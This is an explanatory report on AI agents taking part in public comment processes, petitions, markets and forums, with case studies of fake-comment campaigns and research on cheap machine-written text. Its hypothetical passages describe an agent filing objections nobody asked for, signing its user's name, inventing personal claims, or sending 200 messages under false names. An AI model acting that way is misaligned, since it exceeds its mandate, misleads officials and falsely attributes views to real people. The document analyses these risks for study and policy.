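# How AI agents should behave in forums, markets and civic processes built for people

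## What counts as an AI agent taking part in a human forum?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, filing, buying or bargaining, with little or no human approval of each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Many can open a web page, fill in a form and submit it. That is enough to file a public comment, sign a petition, join an online community, shop or haggle, all activities that people designed for one another. What agents and the people behind them owe the other participants is now a practical question.

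### Agents and principals

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define agents as software systems, built around one or more AI models, that operate in an environment and take actions within it. Other definitions exist, and Staufer and colleagues set conditions for entry to their index instead of choosing among them. An agent had to do most of a task on its own, though it could return to the user for critical decisions. It also had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, cope with loosely worded instructions, and change something outside the conversation with its user. The last condition matters most for public forums, because a text becomes a contribution when someone sends it. A chatbot that only drafts a letter leaves the sending to its user, so it is not yet acting as an agent.

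The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that the agent stays answerable to the principal, who can revoke its mandate. The paper also distinguishes the principal from the delegator, who assigns the task. Usually one person is both, but if a campaign consultant has an agent write letters in the names of local residents, the consultant is the delegator and the letters present the residents as principals. Whether the residents really are principals depends on whether they agreed to the letters.

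A forum cannot tell from a letter's text whether anyone authorised it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats authority as a property of the relationship between an agent and its principal, separate from the agent's internal computational state. An agent's logs might record an instruction, but that record could be wrong or forged, and the recipient of a letter seldom sees the logs. The forum therefore needs another way to check for authorisation.

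### One resident, three submissions

Suppose a regulator proposes a fee on new gas heaters and invites public comments. (The example is adapted from a real proposal, which Southern California's air regulator rejected in 2025 after more than 20,000 emailed objections, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.) A resident opposes the fee because her house would need new wiring for an electric heater. She has access to an AI model, which could contribute to the regulator's file in three quite different ways.

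The resident might describe the wiring problem to the model, ask for a draft, correct it and send it herself. This is an AI-assisted submission: a text drafted with AI that a person has read and sent personally. Nina Mendelson, in a statement attached to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, points out that well-funded companies hire attorneys to draft their comments and that everyone still attributes the views to the companies. Mendelson was defending individuals who borrow wording from advocacy groups, but her reasoning also applies to a model's draft, provided the person has read it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a comment process that repeat players dominate because they can invest in technical arguments, and proposes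 AI tools that would help lay people put what they know into a form an agency can use. Such tools could help the resident, who knows about old wiring but may not know how to write about it for a regulator.

Or she might tell an agent to object on her behalf, then go to work. The agent finds the right web page, writes an objection, signs her name and submits it. This is a delegated submission, in which the agent writes and sends the text on her instruction without her approving the final wording. She has consented to an objection but not to its specific claims. If the agent falsely adds that she has asthma, the regulator receives a false claim under her real name.

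Careful instructions can reduce that danger. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI representatives speak for people in a discussion. The prompt requires each representative to attribute its views to the person it represents, and forbids it to attribute views the person did not express or to accept or reject a proposal for them. But the prompt also lets a representative change the position it argues for if strong evidence against the person's reasons comes up in the discussion. The representative must then guess how the person would have reacted, and it may guess well, but the person has not made that judgment themselves.

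In the remaining case, nobody asks for a comment. The resident has an agent that manages her household bills. It comes across the proposed fee, works out that the fee would cost her money, and files an objection. This is a self-directed submission, a text that an agent sends without any person having asked for it. If the agent signs her name, it also commits false attribution, which means submitting a message under the name of someone who did not agree to it or who does not exist. An instruction to "keep my bills down" does not seem to cover objecting to a fee, but broad instructions leave some cases unclear, and an agent with a broad enough instruction could claim a mandate for almost anything.

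The three kinds differ in the agent's mandate rather than its degree of autonomy. A very autonomous agent can have a mandate, and a closely supervised one can exceed its mandate. Feng and colleagues offer a scale of autonomy on which the user's role runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which fits the example, since the same model could serve the resident in all three cases. But they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even the most autonomous agent on their scale is acting on a request. A self-directed submission has no request behind it, and therefore no mandate.

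The approver's role is also hard to classify. If the resident reads the agent's text before clicking "approve", she has in substance made an AI-assisted submission, but if she clicks without reading, she has delegated. The regulator sees the same comment either way. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents of this type.

Official definitions do not yet make these distinctions. In 2021, before ChatGPT, ACUS defined computer-generated comments as those whose substantive content comes from software rather than humans, and advised agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. Read literally, this definition would cover both the resident who kept most of her model's wording and a script that files a million comments overnight. It classifies comments by who composed the words, but for most purposes it matters more who read them and chose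 to send them.

### What spaces built for people take for granted

Comment periods, petitions, markets and forums rely on a few assumptions that their designers rarely had to write down. Each person has one voice, so ten voices mean ten people. Writing in takes time, so a person who does it probably cares. A name, an address or an account with a history can be traced to a person. That person has a stake in the outcome, because they will pay the fee, own the affected appliance or meet the same forum members tomorrow. If a participant lies or does damage, there is a person to ban, sue or embarrass.

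None of this ever held perfectly. Companies file comments, organisations hand out form letters, and plenty of forum members use pseudonyms. Regulations.gov, the US government's website for comments, has software to check that a commenter is human, and ACUS takes care to distinguish this from making commenters prove who they are. The assumptions survived because breaking them on a large scale took money, labour or some technical skill. (Some lawmakers assume a good deal more: the findings of a 2026 California law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, require "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community".)

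The three kinds of submission put different amounts of strain on them:

| Assumption | AI-assisted | Delegated | Self-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body per voice | Holds | Holds for a single message; fails if the agent sends many that look separate | Fails, since no person is speaking |
| Limited time | Weakens: drafting is quick, but reading and sending still take minutes | Fails: one instruction can produce any number of messages | Fails |
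| Traceable identity | Holds as well as it did before | Holds if the agent truthfully names its principal | Fails unless the agent names whoever runs it |
| A stake in the outcome | Holds | Holds, though the text may misdescribe the stake | Fails for the agent; its owner may have a stake but has expressed no view |
| Someone to hold responsible | Holds | Holds in principle, though the principal may not know what the agent wrote | Doubtful: someone runs the agent, but nobody chose the message |

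Most of the conditions are in the delegated column. A delegated comment can be nearly as sound as a letter the resident wrote herself, or nearly as empty as one with no person behind it, depending on what she told the agent and how faithfully it wrote. The people running the space will often be unable to tell which column a comment belongs in. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Six of the 30 present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

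### What the space collects

How much a broken assumption matters depends on what the space is for. Suppose the resident would have sent one message, but her agent, trying to help, sends 200, each worded differently and under a different name.

A regulatory docket is the public file in which an agency collects information on a proposed rule. Under notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes for most US federal rules, the agency publishes the proposed rule and invites the public to send "data, views, or arguments". It considers the relevant material and issues any final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. According to ACUS, courts also require the agency to show that it considered and answered every comment that raises a significant issue, and they can strike down a rule if it did not. The process "is not a vote", according to the Regulations.gov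 tips for commenters that appear in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Commenter's Checklist*. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, tells commenters on its website that an agency need only respond to distinct arguments and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

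If the docket works as the law describes, the 200 messages contain one argument about wiring, which the agency must answer once. The false names are still wrong, and staff lose time sorting the messages, but the rule should come out the same. False names do the most harm when a comment's value depends on who wrote it. Mendelson gives the example of a comment on a disability rule from a wheelchair user, whose experience is part of the evidence. An agent that invents the wheelchair user plants false evidence with a single message.

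The same 200 messages would badly distort a petition or a vote, because its purpose is to count people and 199 of the signatures or votes would be false. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, which means gaining extra influence by controlling many identities that appear to be separate participants. It is similar to astroturfing, which means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. But an astroturfing campaign may recruit real people who consent, and mislead only about who organised and paid for it, whereas a Sybil attacker needs no supporters. A single signature that an agent adds on the resident's clear instruction does little harm to a petition, because the count still matches the number of people signing.

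In a market or a negotiation, participants want to make a deal. If the agent sends its 200 messages to someone selling a used heater, the seller may take them for 200 buyers and raise the price, or lower it if all the messages are low offers. People have long bought houses and bid at auctions through representatives. The other side mainly needs to know whether the agent can commit its principal, and who will pay. The AI representatives in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* may not accept or reject proposals, so they would be of limited use in a negotiation until their principals returned.

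A forum offers company and mutual help. Two hundred posts about wiring would bury everyone else's conversation, but a single post can also do damage if an agent poses as a person and claims an experience it never had, such as "I went through the same thing last winter". Members answer strangers' questions for free partly because they believe they are helping a person who may one day help them. Whether a forum or a docket is more fragile depends on what the agent does. A docket could absorb a well-argued comment from an undisclosed agent with little loss, while a support group might not recover from finding out that several of its most sympathetic members were software.

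Real spaces also mix these purposes, and lawyers disagree about how dockets mix them. In another statement attached to the ACUS recommendation, Richard Pierce blames the problem of mass comments entirely on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite, and says the number of comments should play no part in a decision. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a plebiscite. But she argues that many statutes ask agencies to weigh values as well as technical facts, which makes ordinary people's preferences relevant, and that a large volume of comments can be a "yellow flag" that the agency should investigate. If Pierce is right, an agent that multiplies the resident's objection does little more than waste the agency's time, at least where officials ignore the number of comments. On Mendelson's view, the agent also distorts information that the agency has reason to use. Her view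 seems closer to how officials behave, particularly on local boards whose members vote on proposals and may face election. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which warns people against treating form letters as votes, says public support or opposition may help guide important policies.

### Four norms

Most proposals for handling agents in these spaces combine some of four norms. Disclosure means telling the other participants that an AI is taking part and, in fuller forms, whom it is acting for. Authorisation means that a named person has consented to a message sent in their name. Rate limits cap how many actions an account, a person or an agent may take in a given time. Abstention means that an agent stays out of a process, or out of one kind of act within it. Following one norm does not prevent the problems that the others address. For example, an agent could truthfully label all 200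 of its petition signatures as AI-generated, but if the organisers still counted them, the total would be too high by 199.

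## What happened when automated comments flooded government dockets?

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, received more than 22 million comments on one proposal. Nearly 18 million were fake. The people responsible needed only lists of names and simple software, not a language model. This is still the best documented case. Later floods of comments have been smaller, and news reports have often blamed them on AI with weak evidence.

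### The net neutrality docket

The FCC was proposing to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies more for faster delivery. Supporters call this principle net neutrality. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the comments on the proposal and published a report in May 2021. According to *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press story on the report (Arbel, 2021), two operations on opposite sides of the issue produced most of the fake comments.

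Broadband for America, an industry group that lists AT&T and Comcast as members, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents a comment. Half a million fake letters also went to Congress. According to internal documents that James's office received, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". The organisers hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* explains that these companies were supposed to use gift cards and sweepstakes to attract consumers to websites and invite them to join the campaign. Almost all of them made up the responses instead, copying names and addresses they already had and saying that these people had agreed. One company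 used records stolen in a data breach and posted online.

A 19-year-old college student in California ran the other operation alone, using automated software and invented names to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments on the same side, many of which gave mailing addresses outside the US. In total, about 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality and 8.5 million opposed it.

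Both operations falsely attributed comments, but the harm differed. The lead generators put millions of real people on the public record as supporting a policy that many of them may have opposed. The student invented commenters, so nobody was impersonated, but the fake comments inflated the count just as much.

Producing this much text took very little skill. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss describes the method behind the largest clusters, which was to divide a sentence into slots and fill each one with near-synonyms. The first slot, for example, could hold "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". Eight slots with three options each give 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, versions of the sentence. Two such sentences in a row give about 43 million combinations, nearly twice the number of comments in the whole docket.

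Outside researchers could spot these patterns afterwards, but they had little evidence except the text, and they seem to have misjudged even which side had more comments. Weiss, drawing on analyses from soon after the comment period, reported about 17 million comments for repeal and 5 million against. James's office later found more than 5 million fake comments against repeal alone.

The timestamps are also easy to misread. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a Pew Research Center study, found nine occasions on which more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. These bursts suggest automation but not necessarily fraud, since an organisation could have collected comments from real supporters and uploaded them in one batch. In the largest burst, of 475,482 comments on July 19, nearly all used variations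 of a text from battleforthenet.com, an advocacy site that offered visitors a form to submit. The advocacy group Fight for the Future objected in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that the Pew study had conflated legitimate grassroots campaigning with attempts to manipulate the docket.

Another burst, on May 24, is harder to explain innocently. In one second, 86,237 comments arrived, no two identical but all assembled from the same stock of interchangeable phrases. Real supporters who use a form letter have no reason to disguise it. Still, the timing and wording cannot show whether the people named had agreed. James's office could establish that for the lead generators because it had records from inside the campaign.

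The FCC had done little to keep fakes out. Its website was supposed to verify each commenter's email address, but Hitlin and colleagues could confirm that it had done so for only 3% of comments. The address example@example.com appeared on 7,513 comments.

Six suppliers agreed to pay a total of about $5 million for their part in the campaign, more than the industry group had spent on it. In 2021, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement (the surrender of profits), and to change how they run advocacy campaigns. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000 in a second round of settlements. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, but it criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning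 signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

According to Law Street Media's account of the report, three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns. They were responsible, by the same account, for another million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two, and the investigation did not show that the fake comments had changed a vote. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article that began as a report to ACUS, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for federal regulation. It reported no known evidence of widespread substantive harm, either to particular rules or to the system. That conclusion draws on interviews with a handful of federal agencies in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. It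 also concerns agencies whose staff sort comments by argument, which some of the local boards flooded since then do less.

### A test with machine-written comments

Synonym templates leave patterns that researchers can find. In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid leaving them. The target was a federal website collecting comments on Idaho's request to add work-reporting requirements to its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes.

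Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar requests from 17 other states, with the names of Idaho and its cities swapped in. The model then generated about 179,000 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program on an old laptop submit them at random intervals over four days. The website seems to have started blocking the laptop after 897 submissions, so the program switched to internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the rest.

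The program submitted 1,001 of the docket's 1,810 comments, or 55%. Many of its comments made arguments like those that had persuaded courts to overturn work requirements elsewhere. Others described made-up experiences. One was written as if by a social worker with 35 years' experience, and another as if by a diabetic worried about losing coverage for the family.

Weiss then asked people recruited online to tell the machine's comments from the rest. The 108 who qualified had classified at least five of six easy examples correctly. They classified the comments from the docket correctly 49.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

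The test showed that a cheap program could supply most of a federal docket with original text that ordinary readers could not pick out. It showed less about agencies, because the readers were not agency staff, who see many comments on one subject and might notice oddities. Weiss had also thrown out roughly half of the comments reviewed, a step that would hardly be necessary with current models. The test cannot show whether the comments would have influenced the decision, because Weiss had marked each one with a hidden code and withdrew them all once the comment period closed.

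### Southern California's 20,000 emails

The gas heater example is based on a real campaign, but much less is certain about this case than the previous one. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails had come in opposing the rules, while items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments.

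The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he has not said who paid for this campaign.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several of the emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent theirs and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

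Three disowned letters out of five replies are very little evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% margin of error would put the share of disowned letters anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because 167 of the people contacted never answered. Someone whose name had been misused might be more likely to reply, out of annoyance, or less likely, because the contact details were wrong. Some people may also have clicked through an advocacy page and forgotten it. If the three remembered correctly, the check found three cases of false attribution. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the batch.

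The shared email address is ambiguous for a similar reason. A platform might send many messages from one address whether it is relaying them for people who agreed to them or inventing them.

AI's role in the campaign is even less certain. Government Technology ran a *Los Angeles Times* article under a headline that calls the comments AI-generated, but the article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since told the *Times* and Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of that denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency found the emails suspect after examining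 language patterns and metadata, but did not conclude that AI had written them.

Klink and Clevinger describe an ordinary, if aggressive, campaign. Clevinger said CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. Klink said the campaign had educated residents about the costs of the rules and made it easy for them to write to the board. CiviClick's records of who clicked what, and when, could presumably confirm or refute this account, but obtaining them would probably take an official investigation.

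Campaigners and politicians have asked for an investigation. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local elected officials called on California's attorney general and four district attorneys to open one in March 2026. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and none seems to have been announced since.

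It is unclear whether the emails defeated the rules. People inside the agency told the *Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but Klink and CiviClick both had reason to exaggerate their success. After the *Times* began asking questions, Klink called the emails part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

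The board faced many other pressures. Southern California Gas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor, Bill Essayli, had warned the board that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would face a legal challenge. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people took part in the board's meeting, online or in person, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost of rewiring their homes. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so the emails might have been decisive, but so might almost any of these other pressures.

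CiviClick has faced similar complaints in North Carolina, where it produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to constituents who had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about, according to a 2025 E&E News report cited by Takemura. As in California, the evidence suggests that some messages were sent without consent, but the total is unknown.

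### The Bay Area, Ohio and New Mexico

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area also received suspicious emails in 2025, while considering their own limits on gas water heaters. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. In March 2026 the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that ten people named as senders said they had never written. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group.

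Ten disowned letters are stronger evidence than three, but some accounts draw broader conclusions than the letters support. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, treats all the emails sent through the Speak4 platform, at least 85, as not really from residents. A resident who agrees to let a platform send a letter has still authorised it, so the emails are not false just because Speak4 sent them. For most of the 85, the public evidence does not show whether the named person agreed. It also does not show what AI contributed.

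Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was still campaigning against the air district's plans. The Council would not say what the money was for. But the suspicious emails date from 2025, so the payment does not show that Chevron funded them. That spring the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year. The emails had urged the district to study the costs to households before enforcing the rule, so they plausibly had some influence, but Green does not establish that they caused the delay.

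In 2026, Ohio regulators refused to let Open Road Renewables build a solar farm in Morrow County that would have cost roughly $98 million. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the regulators acknowledged some of the comments against the project were suspicious, but said they were deferring to the opposition of local governments. The evidence of fakery came from the developer, which had an interest in finding it. According to Kowalski, one of its vice presidents went through the comments before the hearing and found at least 34 in which people had apparently given false names or falsely claimed to live in the county.

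Nobody has shown that AI wrote the 34 fake Ohio comments, and a few people could easily have typed them. That many fakes would go unnoticed in a docket of 22 million, but in a dispute over one county's land they could make opposition look noticeably broader. Still, if the regulators really did rely on local governments, the comments could have affected the result only by influencing those governments first. Ohio's regulators have done little about the problem since, according to a news summary in SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

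New Mexico reacted faster. In August 2026, its environment department changed its online comment portal after reports of fraudulent submissions supporting air quality permits for a controversial data centre (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026).

None of these cases clearly involves an AI agent. The closest is a British service, mentioned in Planning Magazine, that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends the comment to every project under review. A real person would have delegated those submissions, so they are less deceptive than a letter sent in the name of someone who never agreed to it, though a planning office might find them just as hard to manage.

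### Two FCC dockets with almost no AI text

If AI-written comments were swamping regulators generally, they should turn up in routine dockets too. In Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a 2026 post, researchers at a Washington think tank ran every comment from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. One proceeding was about moving telephone networks to internet technology and the other about licensing for satellites. (The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write up the results, and said so at the top.)

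Pangram classified 131 of 144 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, while the other 11 showed some trace of AI. One of the 11, from the satellite operator Embratel, shows how a company might use a model. Its opening sections, on matters such as foreign ownership and surety bonds, read as human. The likely AI text began in later, more formulaic sections, including a five-point proposal on reporting satellite positions. This resembles a law firm reusing a template, and if Embratel's lawyers read the result before filing it, the comment was AI-assisted in the sense used here.

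A flood of automated comments was unlikely in either proceeding. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which sign their filings and want to persuade the FCC's staff on technical points. A flood is useful for simulating popular support, but there was little reason to try that here, because thousands of letters about satellite spacing from supposedly ordinary citizens would look strange. The post makes a similar point, and adds that detection software can miss AI text or flag text that a person wrote and a model only edited.

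AI detectors also cannot show whether the person named on a comment agreed to it, which was the problem in the worst frauds of 2017. Lead generators submitted 8.5 million comments under other people's names, but people had written the texts, so a perfect AI detector would have passed them all. It would also have flagged a comment that a resident drafted with a model, checked and sent herself. The Technology Policy Institute's figures are good evidence that AI had not taken over routine filings at the FCC by early 2026. They do not measure false attribution, and they are weak evidence about heated local disputes like those in California.

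### Counting comments on Regulations.gov

Even the number of comments a docket received can be hard to establish. Until September 2026, anyone could raise the count that Regulations.gov reported for a docket by typing in a larger number.

In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain how a single commenter could inflate a docket's public comment count. Anyone who uploaded an attachment had to say whether it held the views of several people or organisations and, if so, how many. The form accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the docket's total. They tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and by the next day the count had gone from 310 to more than a million.

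The fault had already misled journalists, who reported 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants. The true number was about 164,000, which is still exceptionally high. After Marcum and Haddad published their test in July, the General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on September 4. Six days later it rewrote the label on the count, but it did not correct the old totals.

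To see whether others had used the fault, Marcum and Haddad took a random sample of 300 proposed rules from 2025 and 2026 and compared the comments received with those posted. Most of the totals roughly matched. Some of the largest gaps they describe have quite different explanations:

| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
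| Safety order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably a typed number; nobody has proved it |
| Copyright Office rule on paying royalties | 91,510 | 0 | Probably a typed number; nobody has proved it |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mostly form letters, since the EPA posts one copy to stand for thousands |

The last row shows why a gap is not always evidence of fraud. Everyone who sent a form letter may be a real person, even though the public can see only one copy of it.

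An inflated counter differs from a flood of comments because it misleads outsiders about public opinion without giving agency employees more to read. The Airbus order drew four visible comments, so no employee had to read 656,575. Inflating a counter also takes no AI. Entering the maximum number for each of nine attachments would have added more to a counter than the comments the broadband industry bought for $4.2 million.

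Posted comments give a more reliable picture, because each one is an actual document. Marcum and Paine counted those on rulemaking dockets at Regulations.gov and found steep growth:

| Period | Posted comments per year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1.52 million |

This increase came from a small number of dockets attracting enormous organised responses more often, not from the number of dockets. Most rules still get little attention. The early figures need some caution because agencies moved to the website gradually and uploaded some old comments with unreliable dates, so part of the apparent growth may reflect people switching from paper or other sites.

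These figures exclude comments to the FCC, which has its own comment system. Its net neutrality docket alone received more comments than the 19.8 million that Marcum and Paine found across all rulemaking on Regulations.gov, in records that go back to the 1970s.

Online forms and advocacy groups with large mailing lists can explain much of the latest rise without AI. The first sixfold jump came well before anyone could use a language model to write to an agency, and seven of the ten years in the last period began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. However, ten-year averages could hide a recent surge, and a count of posted comments does not show who wrote them or whether the people named agreed. In October 2026, ACUS published a request for comments on how agencies process public comments.

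## What is lost when taking part no longer costs human effort?

An official who reads a carefully written letter learns what its writer thinks, and can also infer that the writer cared enough to spend half an hour on it. Economists call this a costly signal. It works because people who care little would not make the effort. If an agent can write and send the letter for a few cents, someone who hardly cares can send one, and the official can no longer infer that the writer cared.

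### A worked example

Suppose the proposed fee on gas heaters affects 100,000 people. Each person's stake is the most they would give up, in dollars, to have a say. Stakes average $2 and follow an exponential distribution, in which most people care a little and a few care a lot. The share of people whose stake exceeds x dollars is e<sup>−x/2</sup>. People comment if their stake exceeds the cost of commenting.

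At $20 an hour, a half-hour letter costs $10. The share of people with more than $10 at stake is e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.67%, so about 670 people write. In an exponential distribution, the people above any cut-off exceed it by the overall average, here $2, so the letter writers' stakes average $12. The same arithmetic gives the results for an agent that costs 5 cents:

| | $10 letter | 5-cent agent |
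|---|---|---|
| Comments | about 670 | about 97,500 |
| Average stake of those who comment | $12 | $2.05 |
| Commenters' share of everyone's stakes | 4% | almost 100% |
| Reading time, at five minutes each | about 56 hours | about 8,100 hours |
| Comments if everyone cared twice as much | about 8,200 | about 98,800 |

The agents' principals care barely more than the average person affected, so officials can infer almost nothing about how strongly someone feels from the fact that their agent commented. The total number of agent-written comments is also a poor guide, as the last row shows. If everyone cared twice as much, the number of letters would rise twelvefold, which no official could miss. The number of agent-written comments would rise by about 1%, which could be hidden by ordinary variation such as a drop over a holiday weekend. Having agents state how much their principals care would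 not help much, because an agent can write "I am desperate" as easily as anything else.

However, the 97,500 comments come much closer to covering everyone affected. The 670 letter writers hold only 4% of the total stakes, and their views may be unusual. If the fee would cost a few landlords a great deal and many tenants a little, most of the letters would come from landlords, even if the tenants had more at stake in total. If agents made commenting easy, the tenants would comment too.

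A census is only useful if nobody controls many identities. At 5 cents each, 97,500 comments would cost less than $4,900, so a single company could match the whole affected public by inventing names. Five cents is about a tenth of what the broadband industry's campaign paid for each fake comment in 2017.

The example also assumes that everyone knows about the proposal. With form letters, commenting has long taken only a minute or two, yet most people affected by a rule never send one, often because they haven't heard of the rule. An agent that watches for new proposals would remove that obstacle too. But if it then comments without asking its user, it adds to the number of comments without anyone having cared about the proposal.

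### How readers respond to cheap writing

Legislators have long used their mail to judge which issues matter to voters. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI-written letters would pass for real ones, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues. Kreps and Kriner used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write more. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by the students and some by GPT-3.

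Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The difference was not significant on gun control, health and education, but it was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. At least one legislator noticed something odd about a letter in which a Rebecca Johnson claimed to be a single father, a mistake current models would rarely make.

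The experiment shows that legislators' offices could not reliably tell the two kinds of text apart, even in 2020. It is weaker evidence about effort, because the students' letters were also sent by a program and did not come from constituents either. A reply commits a legislator to very little, so the results do not show that the letters would have changed any votes.

In 2020 few offices had reason to suspect that software had written a letter. Readers who do suspect it may start to give less weight to everything they receive, and employers seem to have done this with job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application included a price and a short written proposal. They used an AI model to score how closely each proposal was tailored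 to the job, with no credit for text copied from the worker's earlier applications. The site's click records showed roughly how long each worker had spent on an application.

Before ChatGPT came out, workers spent an average of less than a minute and a half on each application, but even that short time was informative. A given worker's proposals scored higher when the worker spent longer on them, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored better-tailored proposals, and an improvement of one standard deviation in tailoring raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

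In the data from spring and summer 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. The average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63. Freelancer.com had also added a tool that wrote proposals for workers. Its proposals scored more than twice as high as the average proposal had before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. High scores no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well. The time spent on a proposal still did, but employers could not see it.

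Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. They fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated the market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes a complete loss of information, but real employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

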